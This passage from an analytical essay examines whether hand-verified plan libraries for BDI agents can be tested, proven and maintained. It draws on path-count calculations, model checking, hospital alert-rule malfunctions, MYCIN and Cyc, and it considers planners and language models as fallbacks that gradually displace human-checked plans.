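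The same reasoning works further up. Take a plan with two subgoals and one action before, between and after them. If each subgoal can succeed in S ways and fail in F ways, the plan can succeed in s = S² ways and fail in

f = 1 + F + S + S·F + S²

ways. The terms stand for failure at the first action, the first subgoal, the middle action, the second subgoal and the last action. A goal with two such plans then has 2s + 2fs successful paths, because either plan may work at once or may work after the other has failed. Starting from the repayment subgoal, with S = 4 and F = 2, the plan above it has 16 ways to succeed and 31 to fail, and the goal above that has 32 + 992 = 1,024 successful paths. Without retries it would have eight.

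Winikoff and Cranefield's equations give these counts of successful paths for two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan:

| Depth | Plan nodes | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 42 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |
| 4 | 170 | 32,768 | about 10^52 |

Many of these paths are implausible because they require too many actions to fail. At depth 2, only 426 of the 2,946 successful and failed paths contain two or fewer failed actions. But bigger trees have too many paths to test exhaustively even without the unlikely ones. For a tree with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and three layers, Winikoff and Cranefield kept only the paths in which at most a tenth of the actions failed, and about 10^48 successful ones remained.

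Retries make it impossible to test the agent's behaviour exhaustively. The operator could switch them off, but the agent would then fail far more often. In the same tree, if each action fails 5% of the time, the top-level goal fails 72% of the time without retries and less than 1% of the time with them.

Real trees aren't uniform, so Winikoff and Cranefield examined an industrial one, from a system that Daimler had built to run business processes. The published diagram shows 57 goals. The system offered a choice of plans only at the bottom of the tree, which limited the number of paths, but it still had 294,912 successful paths without retries. With retries, it had between about 10^12 and 3 × 10^20, depending on whether each bottom-layer plan contains one action or four. The developers had specified ten test scenarios, and they reported that one of the big challenges in testing was defining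 conditions that produced the correct execution in all ten, because changing one widely used variable could switch many goals on or off.

Conventional programs can also have too many paths to test exhaustively. One with 62 statements and no loops can have up to about seven billion, and companies routinely ship much longer programs without testing every path. BDI programs have even more paths than conventional programs of the same size, but the path count alone shows only that testing every path is impractical, not that operators will find hand checking inadequate.

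A large number of untested paths in a plan library is also less alarming than it sounds, because every path consists of steps that somebody approved. The shop's agent may refund a customer twice, but it has no plan for emailing her address to a stranger. If the payment tool blocks refunds that total more than the customer paid, that one check prevents double refunds on every path.

### Testing branches instead of paths

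A less demanding standard requires the tests to cover every *edge*, meaning every branch the program can take. Across the tests, each plan must run and each action must both succeed and fail at least once, but the tests needn't try every combination. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, calculated that the tree with 42 plan nodes then needs 141 tests instead of trillions. This is more than the 78 he gave in *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (2016), but still manageable. At ten minutes each, the tests would take about three working days. The most demanding tree he considered, with 471 plan nodes, needs 10,777 tests, or roughly a year's work for one person. Switching off retries hardly lowers these numbers.

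Winikoff describes edge coverage as a minimum even for ordinary software. Agents in particular warrant more, because what an action does can depend on what the agent has already done, including in a plan that later failed. If edge coverage were enough, the premise would look much weaker.

Edge coverage can miss the double refund. In one test, the damage record fails, so *Standard return* takes over and the agent repays the customer once. In another, the apology fails for a customer who still has the broken lamp at home, so no other plan applies and the agent stops. Together, these tests cover the failed apology and the switch to *Standard return*, but neither combines them, so the agent never repays a customer twice. A tester who already suspected the fault would write a test that combines them, but edge coverage doesn't require it.

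Winikoff and Cranefield also suggest keeping trees shallow and sparse. This would suit the refund shop, whose tree has two layers, better than it would suit a robot that needs many ways to recover. As a last resort, they suggest accepting that nobody can assure the agent's behaviour in every situation and adding a double check or a co-pilot, as hospitals and airlines already do with surgeons and pilots.

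### Proving what the agent will choose

Formal verification can cover the combinations that testers leave out. The usual method for BDI agents is *model checking*, in which a program checks a stated property in every state the agent can reach. People choose the property and judge the result, so a library that passes still counts as hand-verified, even though a machine went through the states.

Checking every state can be feasible where testing every path is not, because many paths pass through the same states. Two ten-step procedures running side by side can interleave in 184,756 ways. *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models* (Kräuter, 2024) gives (m+1)^n + 3 as the number of states in a business process diagram with n parallel branches of m steps each. By that formula, the two procedures have only 124 states. But the number of states grows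 exponentially with the number of branches, and six ten-step branches have about 1.8 million.

Simple structural checks take even less time. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that checks agent workflow graphs before they run. It checks a graph of 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second. The real workflows in the paper's collection had only 5 to 12 nodes. Operators with workflows that small have hardly faced the combinatorial problem yet, but they could face it quickly if they start connecting workflows.

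In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) describe a method for verifying the decisions of BDI agents and apply it to search and rescue, satellites and a car's cruise control. They first list everything the agent could perceive. A model checker then explores all combinations of those perceptions, so they don't have to predict how the world will behave. This includes combinations that a person writing tests might not think of.

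The method achieves this by proving something narrower than safety in the world. Here □ means "at every future moment" and B means "the agent believes". An operator would like to prove □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, but Dennis and colleagues prove □B¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. They say the guarantees are about the system's decisions, "not about its external effects". A separate analysis of the equipment that carries out the actions is needed to establish what they accomplish.

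The shop could use this method to address its double refund. A programmer has the agent record each repayment as a belief and adds a condition that blocks any repayment for an order already on record. The model checker can then prove that the agent never repays an order it believes it has repaid, whatever fails and in whatever order. But if the bank sends the money and its confirmation gets lost, the agent concludes that the payment failed, doesn't record it, and gives the customer store credit as well. The customer is then refunded twice even though the proof is correct, because the proof only covers repayments the agent believes it has made.

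Computing time also limits how much of a plan library people can check. In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield considered model checking promising but still limited to quite small agent systems, and they noted that one prominent approach left out failure handling. The best-known tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), checks every possible execution of the agent's actual program, so nobody has to trust a simplified model of the code. But Dennis and colleagues warn that checking programs directly is typically much slower. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), AJPF explores the whole state space again for each property.

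The operator does this work before deployment, however, not while the agent is running. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives that as a reason to build robots around a BDI agent. It also suggests translating the formal properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can tell whether they match what the system is supposed to do. This matters because proving the wrong property doesn't help. "Never repay an order twice", for instance, would forbid the shop from refunding two items from one order on different days.

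Hand checking falls behind if people have to try every combination, but tools can do that part. It is harder to automate deciding which properties matter and confirming that actions do what the plans assume.

### Plans that stop matching the world

Those assumptions can be true when somebody approves a plan and false a year later. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that patrols four points in a loop. Its plans assume that the action "move from 0 to 1" ends at point 1. When an obstacle appears on that stretch, the robot steers around it and ends up at point 3. The plans haven't changed, and any proof about them still holds given its assumptions, but the patrol no longer works.

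Their remedy starts with a written description of what each action should achieve. The agent compares this description with what it observes after the action and logs the recent results. If an action fails too often, the agent works out a new description from the log, and an automatic planner patches the affected plans. The robot might then travel from 0 to 1 by way of 3. The log is compatible with a hand-verified library because it could simply alert an engineer, but the automatic patching is not. An operator who starts with monitoring can therefore end up eroding the library by letting the agent make its own repairs.

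Hospitals have documented how long an expired check can go unnoticed. Many use decision-support rules, which are if-then rules in the patient-record system that remind doctors to order a test or reconsider a drug. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four failures of these rules at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

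One rule covered amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage thyroid function. It reminded doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for a year and had no recent test. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Reminders continued for existing patients, whose records kept the old code, but didn't appear for patients who started the drug later. The number of reminders fell so slowly that nobody noticed until February 2013, when one of the investigators happened to use the rule in a demonstration and no reminders appeared for his test patients. The hospital fixed the rule the next day. The investigators estimated that the system had failed to show 9,774 reminders by then.

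That accident led them to chart how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared. The chart for lead tests in two-year-olds had a gap of 850 days. Somebody had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status without filling in any values, so the rule could never apply. The person may have meant to edit a different rule. The official change log didn't record the edit, and a fault had made the automatic log useless, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. About 177,000 alerts had failed to appear, though one child could account for several of them.

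People notice a false alert much sooner than a missing one. In the other two cases, the system produced too many alerts, and doctors complained almost at once. In one, the system suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy after a software upgrade. In the other, an outside drug-classification service stopped recognising aspirin and similar medicines after a server restart, so doctors got reminders to prescribe them to patients who were already taking them. Finding the cause still took several weeks, but nobody needed a lucky demonstration to learn that something was wrong.

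The hospital had written its own record system, which might have made it unusual. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) therefore examined five years of data on 226 rules at an Oregon hospital that used a widely sold system. It found 21 suspicious patterns and confirmed four as malfunctions, none of which analysts or users had noticed before. Staff had switched off a flu-vaccination reminder at the end of a season, as they did every year, and forgotten to switch it back on. Another rule applied to a clinic department that no longer existed in the system.

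Those four malfunctions amount to about one a year for a hospital with 200 rules. The investigators couldn't classify nine of the other patterns, and if all nine were malfunctions, the rate would be nearly four a year. At either rate, malfunctions are rare enough that staff could easily come to trust the rules. But if faults last for years, some rule is probably broken at any given time.

Some malfunctions come from errors that were present when a rule was first checked, rather than from later changes. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 cases from 14 American sites. The most common causes were mistakes in building or designing the rule, which a perfect initial check would have caught. New drug and laboratory codes were the next most common cause. Faults were discovered mainly through user reports, so the collection probably underrepresents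 those that users don't notice.

An agent that runs on plans would make some of these failures easier to see. If a changed code stops a refund plan from applying, the requests go to a clerk, who will notice the extra work. A plan that applies when it shouldn't can be much harder to notice. Suppose the shop's delivery company starts marking a parcel as "returned" when the customer prints the label, and the agent's belief that the item is back in the warehouse depends on that mark. *Standard return* would then refund customers who haven't sent anything back. They are unlikely to complain, and the agent would still be obeying every approved condition.

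Rereading the library wouldn't reveal this, just as rereading the amiodarone rule wouldn't have revealed a code change in another system. Statistical monitoring might reveal it. Kassakian and colleagues found that standard control charts picked up 18 of the 19 suspicious patterns they could be applied to. But the charts also flagged 44 rules that had looked normal to the expert, and someone has to investigate every flag. About a third of all the rules were too irregular for the method.

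Wright, Hickman and colleagues recommend running old rules as well as new ones in the live system after every related change and every major upgrade. That adds to the upkeep of entries nobody has edited. If each of n entries takes c hours a year to retest, the library needs an extra c·n hours a year. At half an hour each, a library as large as XCON's 6,200 rules would need 3,100 hours, somewhat less than two people working full time. The time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the library, but the shop would have to send test orders through the real delivery company and bank, and learn of their changes in time to know when to retest.

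## What happens to tasks that no stored plan covers

Retesting keeps the shop's existing plans correct, but it doesn't help the man whose lamp arrived after the wedding, because the library never had a plan for his case. The premise about the edge of the library is that libraries handle such cases badly and that enough of them keep arriving to matter. Expert systems provide good evidence for the first claim. Whether the second is true depends on how an operator's tasks are distributed, so the answer can differ enormously between two operators with libraries of the same size.

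### Three ways to fail at the edge

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually gave no sign of having reached their limits. Its main example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis and scored about as well as specialists in that field. Hospitals never put MYCIN into routine use, so its failures were found by people trying it out rather than through harm to patients.

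In the mildest kind of failure, no plan applies. MYCIN was finished before doctors understood the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease, and the program returned "unrecognized response" if a user typed in the name of a new bacterium. *A Formal Approach to Embedding First-Principles Planning in BDI Agent Systems* (Xu, Bauters and colleagues, 2018) describes a household robot that has no plan for an overturned clothes rack or an overflowing bathroom. The robot can't help, but the failure is easy to detect because the set of applicable plans is empty.

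Applying the wrong plan is worse than having no plan that applies. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues describe the "pregnant male syndrome", in which an expert system infers pregnancy from a man's laboratory results because it has no rule that only females become pregnant. They suspect the story is apocryphal. BBVA OpenMind retells a similar one about a medical program that diagnosed a car with measles. The mammogram reminder for a two-month-old boy in Boston is better documented than either. In the refund shop, a customer might send a photo of a $150 heater that caught fire. The photo shows damage, the purchase is recent and the price is low, so *Damaged item* applies. The agent refunds her and apologises, but nobody starts a safety recall.

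A stored plan can also match a task even though one of the plan's assumptions is false. When McCarthy told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the disease long before that. The treatment depended on him surviving for two weeks. A doctor would have known to treat the diarrhoea as well, which is why McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense.

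A designer who loosens the conditions for using a plan leaves fewer cases without one, but allows more plans to run where they don't belong. Looser conditions also make coverage easy to overstate. If the shop counts every request for which some plan applied, the burning heater counts as covered, even though the library has no suitable plan for it.

### How much demand lies beyond the library

Suppose the tasks an agent receives fall into N types, and rank them from the most common to the rarest. Suppose also that frequency falls as 1/rank, so the tenth type is a tenth as common as the first. The share of tasks that belong to the type at rank k is then

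p(k) = (1/k) / H(N), where H(N) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

H(N) is called a harmonic number, and it is very close to ln N + 0.577 + 1/(2N). If the library has one suitable plan for each of the n most common types, its coverage is

C(n) = H(n) / H(N).

With 10,000 task types, the top 100 plans cover H(100)/H(10,000) = 5.187/9.788, or 53% of tasks. The top 1,000 cover H(1,000)/H(10,000) = 7.485/9.788, or 76%. Each tenfold increase in the library adds about 23.5 percentage points, and 90% coverage takes about 3,760 plans.

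At 100,000 tasks a year, the most common type would arrive about 10,200 times, the hundredth most common 102 times, the thousandth ten times and the 10,000th about once. A library with plans for the 1,000 most common types would leave the other 9,000 uncovered. Each of those is rare, but together they would account for about 23,500 tasks a year.

These results depend heavily on how steeply frequency falls.

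| Frequency of a type | Coverage of top 100 plans | Coverage of top 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all types | 1% | 10% |
| Falls as 1/√rank | 9% | 31% |
| Falls as 1/rank | 53% | 76% |
| Falls as 1/rank^1.5 | 93% | 98% |

Coverage also depends on the number of task types. If there are a million types and frequency falls as 1/rank, plans for the 1,000 most common types cover only 52% of tasks. The harmonic series has no upper limit, so the coverage of any fixed library shrinks towards zero as the number of types grows. If frequency falls as 1/rank^1.5 instead, the series has a limit, and 100 plans would cover at least 92% of tasks however many types there were.

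The 1/rank curve is an assumption, and an operator should measure the real one. The shop could take a year's requests, sort them by the plan that would suit each one, and count how many fall under each plan. Its records will lack the rarest types, but the Good–Turing estimate gives a simple correction. The chance that the next task is of an unseen type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of tasks seen. If 2,000 types each appear once among 100,000 requests, about 2% of the next requests will be of types that aren't in the records. This estimate will be too low if customers have learned that the shop refuses unusual requests and have stopped sending them.

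A rule base can cover most cases when its input is well defined. Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 XCON configured over 97% of the orders Digital received for VAX-11 computers. Most of these orders were unique, so a library with one stored answer per order would have covered hardly any of them, but XCON could combine its rules. Plans can also be combined, through variables and subgoals, so the only task types that matter in the model are those that no combination of existing plans can serve.

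But Digital's customers chose from a catalogue, and the first prototype already had a database of about 4,000 parts. A customer writing to the refund shop can ask for anything. The claim that requests will keep falling outside the stored plans is therefore weak for an agent that reads order forms and much stronger for one that reads free text.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down everything else

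If an agent fails because it lacks knowledge that any person would have, one remedy is to write that knowledge down too. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began doing this in 1984 with the Cyc project. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) observed that people fall back on more general knowledge when their expert knowledge fails them, and they wanted programs to be able to do the same.

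The team planned to encode both the facts stated in encyclopedia articles and whatever the writer assumed the reader already knew. One of its examples is "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To follow this, a reader has to infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news, which depends on knowing how news of famous people spreads. The team estimated that encyclopedias contain about 400 types of article. Its first big milestone was to encode one of each, which would take about 10,000 entries.

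A worked example in the same paper shows how this was supposed to cure brittleness. A medical expert system has the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has X. The rule fails if the patient lies. In an ordinary expert system, somebody adds that exception after a wrong diagnosis, and then the next exception after the next one. In Cyc, the author only has to state that an interview question is a kind of querying. Querying is a kind of communicating, and the entry for communicating lists its constraints, for example that the listener understands the message. The program collects all the constraints c₁, …, cₘ that the action inherits and negates each one:

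ways to fail = {not c₁, not c₂, …, not cₘ}.

For the interview question, this gives six exceptions. The patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or not wanted to tell the truth, and the doctor may have misunderstood the reply, forgotten what it meant or not really wanted to ask. An entry written once could supply exceptions to thousands of rules. With such a layer, the designers of a refund library might have noticed that a delivery company's "returned" mark is also a message and can be wrong.

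*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that ten years and a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and about a million hand-written statements. The team had to rebuild the system's foundations along the way. It had to attach each statement to the contexts in which it held, because even the statement that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts is false during heart surgery. It also moved to a more expressive language and largely gave up numerical certainty scores, which became unmanageable once dozens of people were inventing them. Lenat wrote that he and Shepherd had started out "knowing we had little chance of success", but saw no alternative. He hoped that a million statements would be enough for the program to start gathering more by reading text.

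The project survived by selling services. According to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005), Lenat's company had 54 employees and valued its services mainly because they paid for the knowledge base. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a tool that found suitable patients for doctors and another that looked for insider trading. The second tool flagged one possible case after inferring from an organisational chart that two people who had once sat next to each other must know each other. Lenat had this kind of common-sense inference in mind. But people still had to add new information to the knowledge base for the patient search.

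In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Liu adds that the company's secrecy and insularity made matters worse. Those totals come to about 15,000 rules per person-year, compared with 56 at Digital. Cyc's rules were presumably much simpler, and the program may have generated some of them, but the main obstacle seems to have been how much there was to write rather than how fast people could write it.

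Wolfram (2023), a sympathetic critic, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, though he never managed to use it. Lenat defended Cyc by arguing that programs would need common-sense knowledge sooner or later, whoever supplied it, and he seems to have been right. Language models have since absorbed a great deal of it from text, but in a form that nobody can read through and approve. Cyc is strong evidence against trying to make a hand-verified library cover every task, but weaker evidence on whether a refund shop could cover 97% of its own requests.

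### Programs that flag unfamiliar cases

An operator who can't write a plan for every task may still be able to detect when a task falls outside the stored plans. In the 1990s, Compton and his colleagues developed a method for this called *prudence*, based on Ripple-Down Rules. For every path through the rules, the software records the values it has seen for each attribute of a case, or the highest and lowest values if the attribute is a number. When a case has a value outside that record, the software gives its usual conclusion with a warning that somebody should check it. If the expert accepts the conclusion, the software adds the new value to the record. If not, she adds a correction, and the software starts a separate record for it from that one case.

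Comparing each new case with earlier cases on the same path would catch the pregnant man. Every earlier case on the path to "pregnant" was female, so the first male would trigger a warning even though nobody wrote a rule about sex. The comparison might also catch the delivery company's change. If the shop records the time between printing a label and the parcel's return, and the shortest time so far is two days, a return after two minutes would stand out.

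In a first study, an expert rebuilt 600 medical rules by hand. The software warned about every error, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. Compton and colleagues then ran larger tests with a simulated expert, a program that chose corrections using an existing rule base. On 21,822 thyroid cases, starting with no rules, the software warned about 92% of the errors. When the simulated expert corrected only the errors that came with a warning, the share fell to 86%, with undetected errors in 0.4% of cases and unnecessary warnings in about 15%.

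Most of the missed errors involved combinations of values that were each within the range seen before. For example, one slightly abnormal blood result means little, but several together may indicate a disorder. The method did worse on games, where the importance of one position depends on the others. It missed 19% of errors in a set of chess endgames and 28% in tic-tac-toe. The researchers considered recording pairs of values as well, but this would take 496 tables for the 32 attributes in the thyroid data, and they expected it to cause more false alarms.

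When the software kept one record per conclusion instead of one per path, it missed 52% of the errors in the thyroid data. Different paths can lead to the same conclusion, and pooling their cases made the range of normal values too wide. The shop should therefore keep separate records for *Repay to card* when *Damaged item* calls it and when *Standard return* does, because a pattern that is normal for one may be suspicious for the other.

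The agent can determine exactly when no stored plan applies, but detecting a wrong plan or a false assumption will probably always involve a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. At a 15% false-alarm rate, a shop with 100,000 requests a year would have to review 15,000 warnings about requests that its plans had handled correctly.

### Refusing, handing over, adding a plan or generating one

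Once the agent or its software has detected an uncovered task, the operator has four options.

| Response | What the customer waits for | Safety property | The next similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing, since the request fails | Kept | Fails again |
| Pass it to a person | A free clerk | Kept for the agent, though the clerk may improvise | Goes to a clerk again |
| Ask for a new plan | Somebody to write and check it | Kept | The new plan handles it |
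| Generate a plan | Usually seconds or minutes | Lost unless another reliable check replaces the human one | The agent generates again or reuses the result |

Asking for a new plan is the only option that enlarges the hand-verified library, but it makes sense only for tasks that recur. Suppose a plan takes eight hours to write, test and approve, and a clerk can handle a case in ten minutes. The plan then saves time only after 48 cases. In the 1/rank model with 100,000 tasks a year, the type at rank k arrives about 10,200/k times a year. Plans for types up to about rank 210 would make up the time spent on them within a year, and those up to about rank 1,060 within five. A sensible operator stops adding plans beyond that point, so the library settles at around 1,000 entries and nearly a quarter of the tasks remain outside it.

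This supports the claim that demand continues for tasks that no stored plan covers, but it doesn't show that the operator has to generate plans for them. If people spend ten minutes on each, 23,500 tasks a year take about 3,900 hours, or the work of a little over two people. Many operators could accept that workload, and handling the tasks this way preserves the safety property. It would be harder for an agent that works at night or has a thousand times as many tasks.

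### Planners and language models as a fallback

BDI researchers have mostly tried to fill the gap by generating plans. Xu, Lumley and colleagues, in *A Practical Operational Semantics for Classical Planning in BDI Agents*, add a *classical planner* to Jason and to another BDI platform. A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to a goal state. People have to describe each action a by its precondition, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. If the precondition holds in state s, the next state is

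f(a, s) = (s without the facts that a deletes) ∪ (the facts that a adds).

The agent calls the planner when an action's precondition fails and no backup plan works, when no stored plan applies to an event, or when a programmer has written a direct call into a plan. In the first case, the planner tries to make the blocked action possible again. When no plan applies, the software by default takes the first relevant plan and gives the planner that plan's condition as its goal. Once the condition is true, the approved plan can run.

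For the man with the late lamp, the first relevant plan is *Standard return*, whose unmet condition is that the item is back in the warehouse. The planner might therefore send him a return label. When the lamp reached the warehouse, the agent would refund the full price, although he had asked to keep the lamp and get half his money back. Xu and colleagues suggest that a later version could look for the plan whose condition is closest to the current situation, but this would still lead the agent to a settlement that somebody wrote in advance.

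Using conditions as goals also creates a safety problem, because people usually write conditions as limits. Suppose the shop has deleted the card a customer paid with and she hasn't agreed to accept store credit, so neither repayment plan applies. The planner's goal becomes "card on file", and the library has an action that saves card details. If that action's description doesn't distinguish the original card from any other, the planner can save whatever card the caller offers, and *Repay to card* will send the money there. Humans approved each action and stored plan, but nobody approved combining them for this purpose.

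Xu and colleagues give a guarantee called strong progress, which means that some rule for what to do next always applies after the agent has called the planner. This prevents the agent from getting stuck, but it doesn't make the generated plan acceptable. In tests, connecting the agent to the planner added little overhead. Translating 1,000 beliefs for the planner took less than 35 milliseconds, and loading the finished plan took even less. These tests used artificial beliefs and plans, left out the planner's own search time, and don't show that the plans are good.

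Writing exact descriptions of every action is a lot of work. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues avoid it by having a language model write the missing plan from the names of the agent's goals, beliefs and actions, along with short plain-English explanations. The new plan can use only actions the agent already has, but it can introduce new goals. If the agent has no plan for one of those goals, it calls the model again. The new plans are then added to the library. Opening a closed library to generated plans takes very little code, because it needs only one default plan that responds to any goal without a plan by generating one and trying again.

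Ciatto and colleagues tested this on an agent that had to find its way home on a grid with no stored plans. Each of four language models had five attempts. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all five, Claude 3.7 in three, DeepSeek V3 in two and Gemini 2.5 Pro in one. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the success rates are weak evidence of what a fallback could do now. More relevant to safety, the team also counted how often the generated plans used existing goals in ways that didn't match their intended meaning. Plans from GPT-4.1, the most successful model, did so most often, once per run on average, while those from Claude and Gemini never did. Five runs per model on a toy task can't establish a pattern, but an operator who tracked only task success would have missed this misuse of goals.

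Both designs handle a missing plan, and the planner also handles a failed action. Neither helps when the wrong plan applies and runs without failing. Even if the shop used the best available model as a fallback, the owner of the burning heater would still get a refund and an apology, because nothing would trigger the fallback.

### How a fallback comes to handle much of the work

In the 1/rank model, a fallback would handle 24% of tasks from the first day if the agent had 1,000 stored plans, and 47% if it had 100. Designers usually present a fallback as a last resort, which suggests that the agent will rarely need it, but neither team measured how often an agent in real use would call one.

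The share is higher if a task has several parts. An agent chooses a plan for each subgoal, so a long task has many chances to reach the edge. If the library covers each subgoal with probability q, and the gaps are independent, the chance that a task with m subgoals needs the fallback at least once is

1 − q^m.

If each task has ten subgoals and stored plans cover each subgoal with an independent 95% probability, about 40% of tasks will include at least one subgoal for which nobody has checked a plan. An operator could still truthfully report that stored plans handled 95% of subgoals.

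The fallback's share of tasks may also grow over time because the fallback hides problems. In a system without one, a clerk gets the refund requests when a changed product code stops a plan from applying, notices the extra work and complains. If the model handles those requests instead, nobody complains. Suppose 10% of the remaining plans, for common and rare tasks alike, stop applying each year and nobody repairs them. Coverage that started at 76% falls to 45% after five years, and the fallback handles the other 55%. Digital changed about half of XCON's rules every year, so 10% is not an extreme assumption.

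Customers may also send more odd requests if the shop begins to settle them instead of refusing them. With a starting library of 1,000 plans, if uncovered requests doubled and the rest stayed the same, the fallback's share would rise from 24% to 38%, even if no stored plan failed.

Storing the generated plans makes the trend harder to see. When a second customer asks about a late wedding present, the agent reuses the plan that the model wrote for the first, and the software records an ordinary library match instead of a call to the model. Calls to the model may fall every month while the share of tasks that run on unchecked plans keeps rising. To track erosion, the operator would have to record who, if anyone, checked each plan and count the tasks that used at least one unchecked plan.

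## How hand-written systems ended: neglect, absorption and replacement

A fallback takes work away from the stored plans but leaves them in place. The fourth premise is that operators have abandoned whole libraries before, and companies did stop using most of the early commercial expert systems. But hand-written rules can end in different ways. An operator may neglect them until nobody can keep them up to date, or let other software absorb them, in which case people go on writing and checking rules under another name. It may also replace them with a system that doesn't need them, and only this leads directly to an agent that acts on plans nobody has checked.

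### Systems that nobody looked after

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) reports a telephone survey of an important subset of the commercial expert systems from the early and mid-1980s listed in a 1987 catalogue. Between 1987 and 1992, companies abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive.

If exactly a third of the systems survived five years and companies dropped a constant share each year, the yearly survival rate s satisfies s⁵ = 1/3, so s is about 0.80. Companies would then have dropped about a fifth of the remaining systems each year, and half of the original systems in a little over three years.

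This is better evidence than a count of published successes, because the list was made before anyone knew how the systems would fare. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, but companies like to publicise a system when it starts working and seldom announce that they have stopped using it. Gill's figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for ordinary business software of the same age, which companies also retire, often after a reorganisation unrelated to how well it works.

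According to Gill, the most significant causes of many systems' short lives appeared to be managerial: users didn't accept the system, its developers left, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed. Missed technical or economic targets were not the cause. This is evidence against the idea that rule bases simply grew until they collapsed. It doesn't rule out upkeep as a cause, since two of the four causes concern who will do it. People explaining by telephone why their company dropped a project may also prefer to mention a reorganisation rather than faults in their own rules.

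Even a small library could end this way. If only one person at the refund shop knows how to write plans and she leaves, the five existing plans still run, but nobody can repair one that breaks or add a sixth. One trained colleague would probably be enough to keep the library going.

Simple arithmetic shows how much damage ordinary staff turnover could do. Suppose each system depends on one person, one in five such people leaves each year, and nobody trains a successor. After five years, 0.8⁵ or 33% of the systems still have a maintainer, which happens to match Gill's proportion. If two people know each system and leave independently, the share with at least one maintainer is

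1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 55%.

With three people, it is about 70%. The match with Gill's figure doesn't prove what the causes were, but dependence on one person seems to have been common. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) mentions a study of 130 expert systems at the chemicals company DuPont, most of which were very small and built by a single developer.

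Nurminen and colleagues also followed eight systems they had helped develop at Nokia's research centre between 1986 and 1990. They chose applications with a long record of industrial use, so the group isn't typical, but it shows what happened to these systems after the launch reports ended.

| System | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing boiler plants | A separate company took it over in 1989 and kept developing it |
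| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface stayed in use |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Passed to a new company in 1992, which merged with ICL in 1996 |
| CabCon | Configuring cables | Never got past limited, mainly experimental use, which ended in 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | In use until about 1997 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | In use until about 1992 |
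| DXLib | Managing technical documents | Still in use after more than a decade |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | Probably still in use after more than a decade |

DXCON fits Gill's account well. Staff configured several hundred deliveries with it, and Nokia stopped using it when the market for fixed telephone exchanges shrank. CabCon and RFT fit less well. Cables came in too many forms for CabCon's rules to produce good enough designs, and users found it clumsy to correct the designs by hand. RFT was meant to collect design rules from experienced engineers for less experienced colleagues to use. A prototype was relatively easy to build, but updating and maintaining the rules became a problem. Nurminen and colleagues therefore give some support to the premises about upkeep and coverage, although Gill found that such technical failures were not the main reason systems disappeared.

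When a company dropped an expert system in 1990, people presumably went back to doing the work themselves in most cases. That was slower but fairly harmless, because nobody ended up relying on unchecked plans. A company that loses the only person who understands its plan library can now let a model handle the work instead. If the refund shop already has a model as a fallback, this happens without anyone deciding it, because the model takes over the requests that the plans no longer match. When a plan library has a capable model behind it, neglecting the library may therefore lead to the model replacing it.

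### Rules that moved into other software

Counting abandoned expert systems also overstates how far companies gave up on hand-written rules. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) records a meeting at which people who had founded, run or studied expert-system companies tried to explain the industry's decline and disagreed about nearly everything. Paul Harmon, who had written a newsletter on the industry, thought there had never been enough demand. Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, thought the tools were too hard to use, and recalled customers switching off advanced features because they didn't understand them. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, quoted the head of Fujitsu's laboratories: "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

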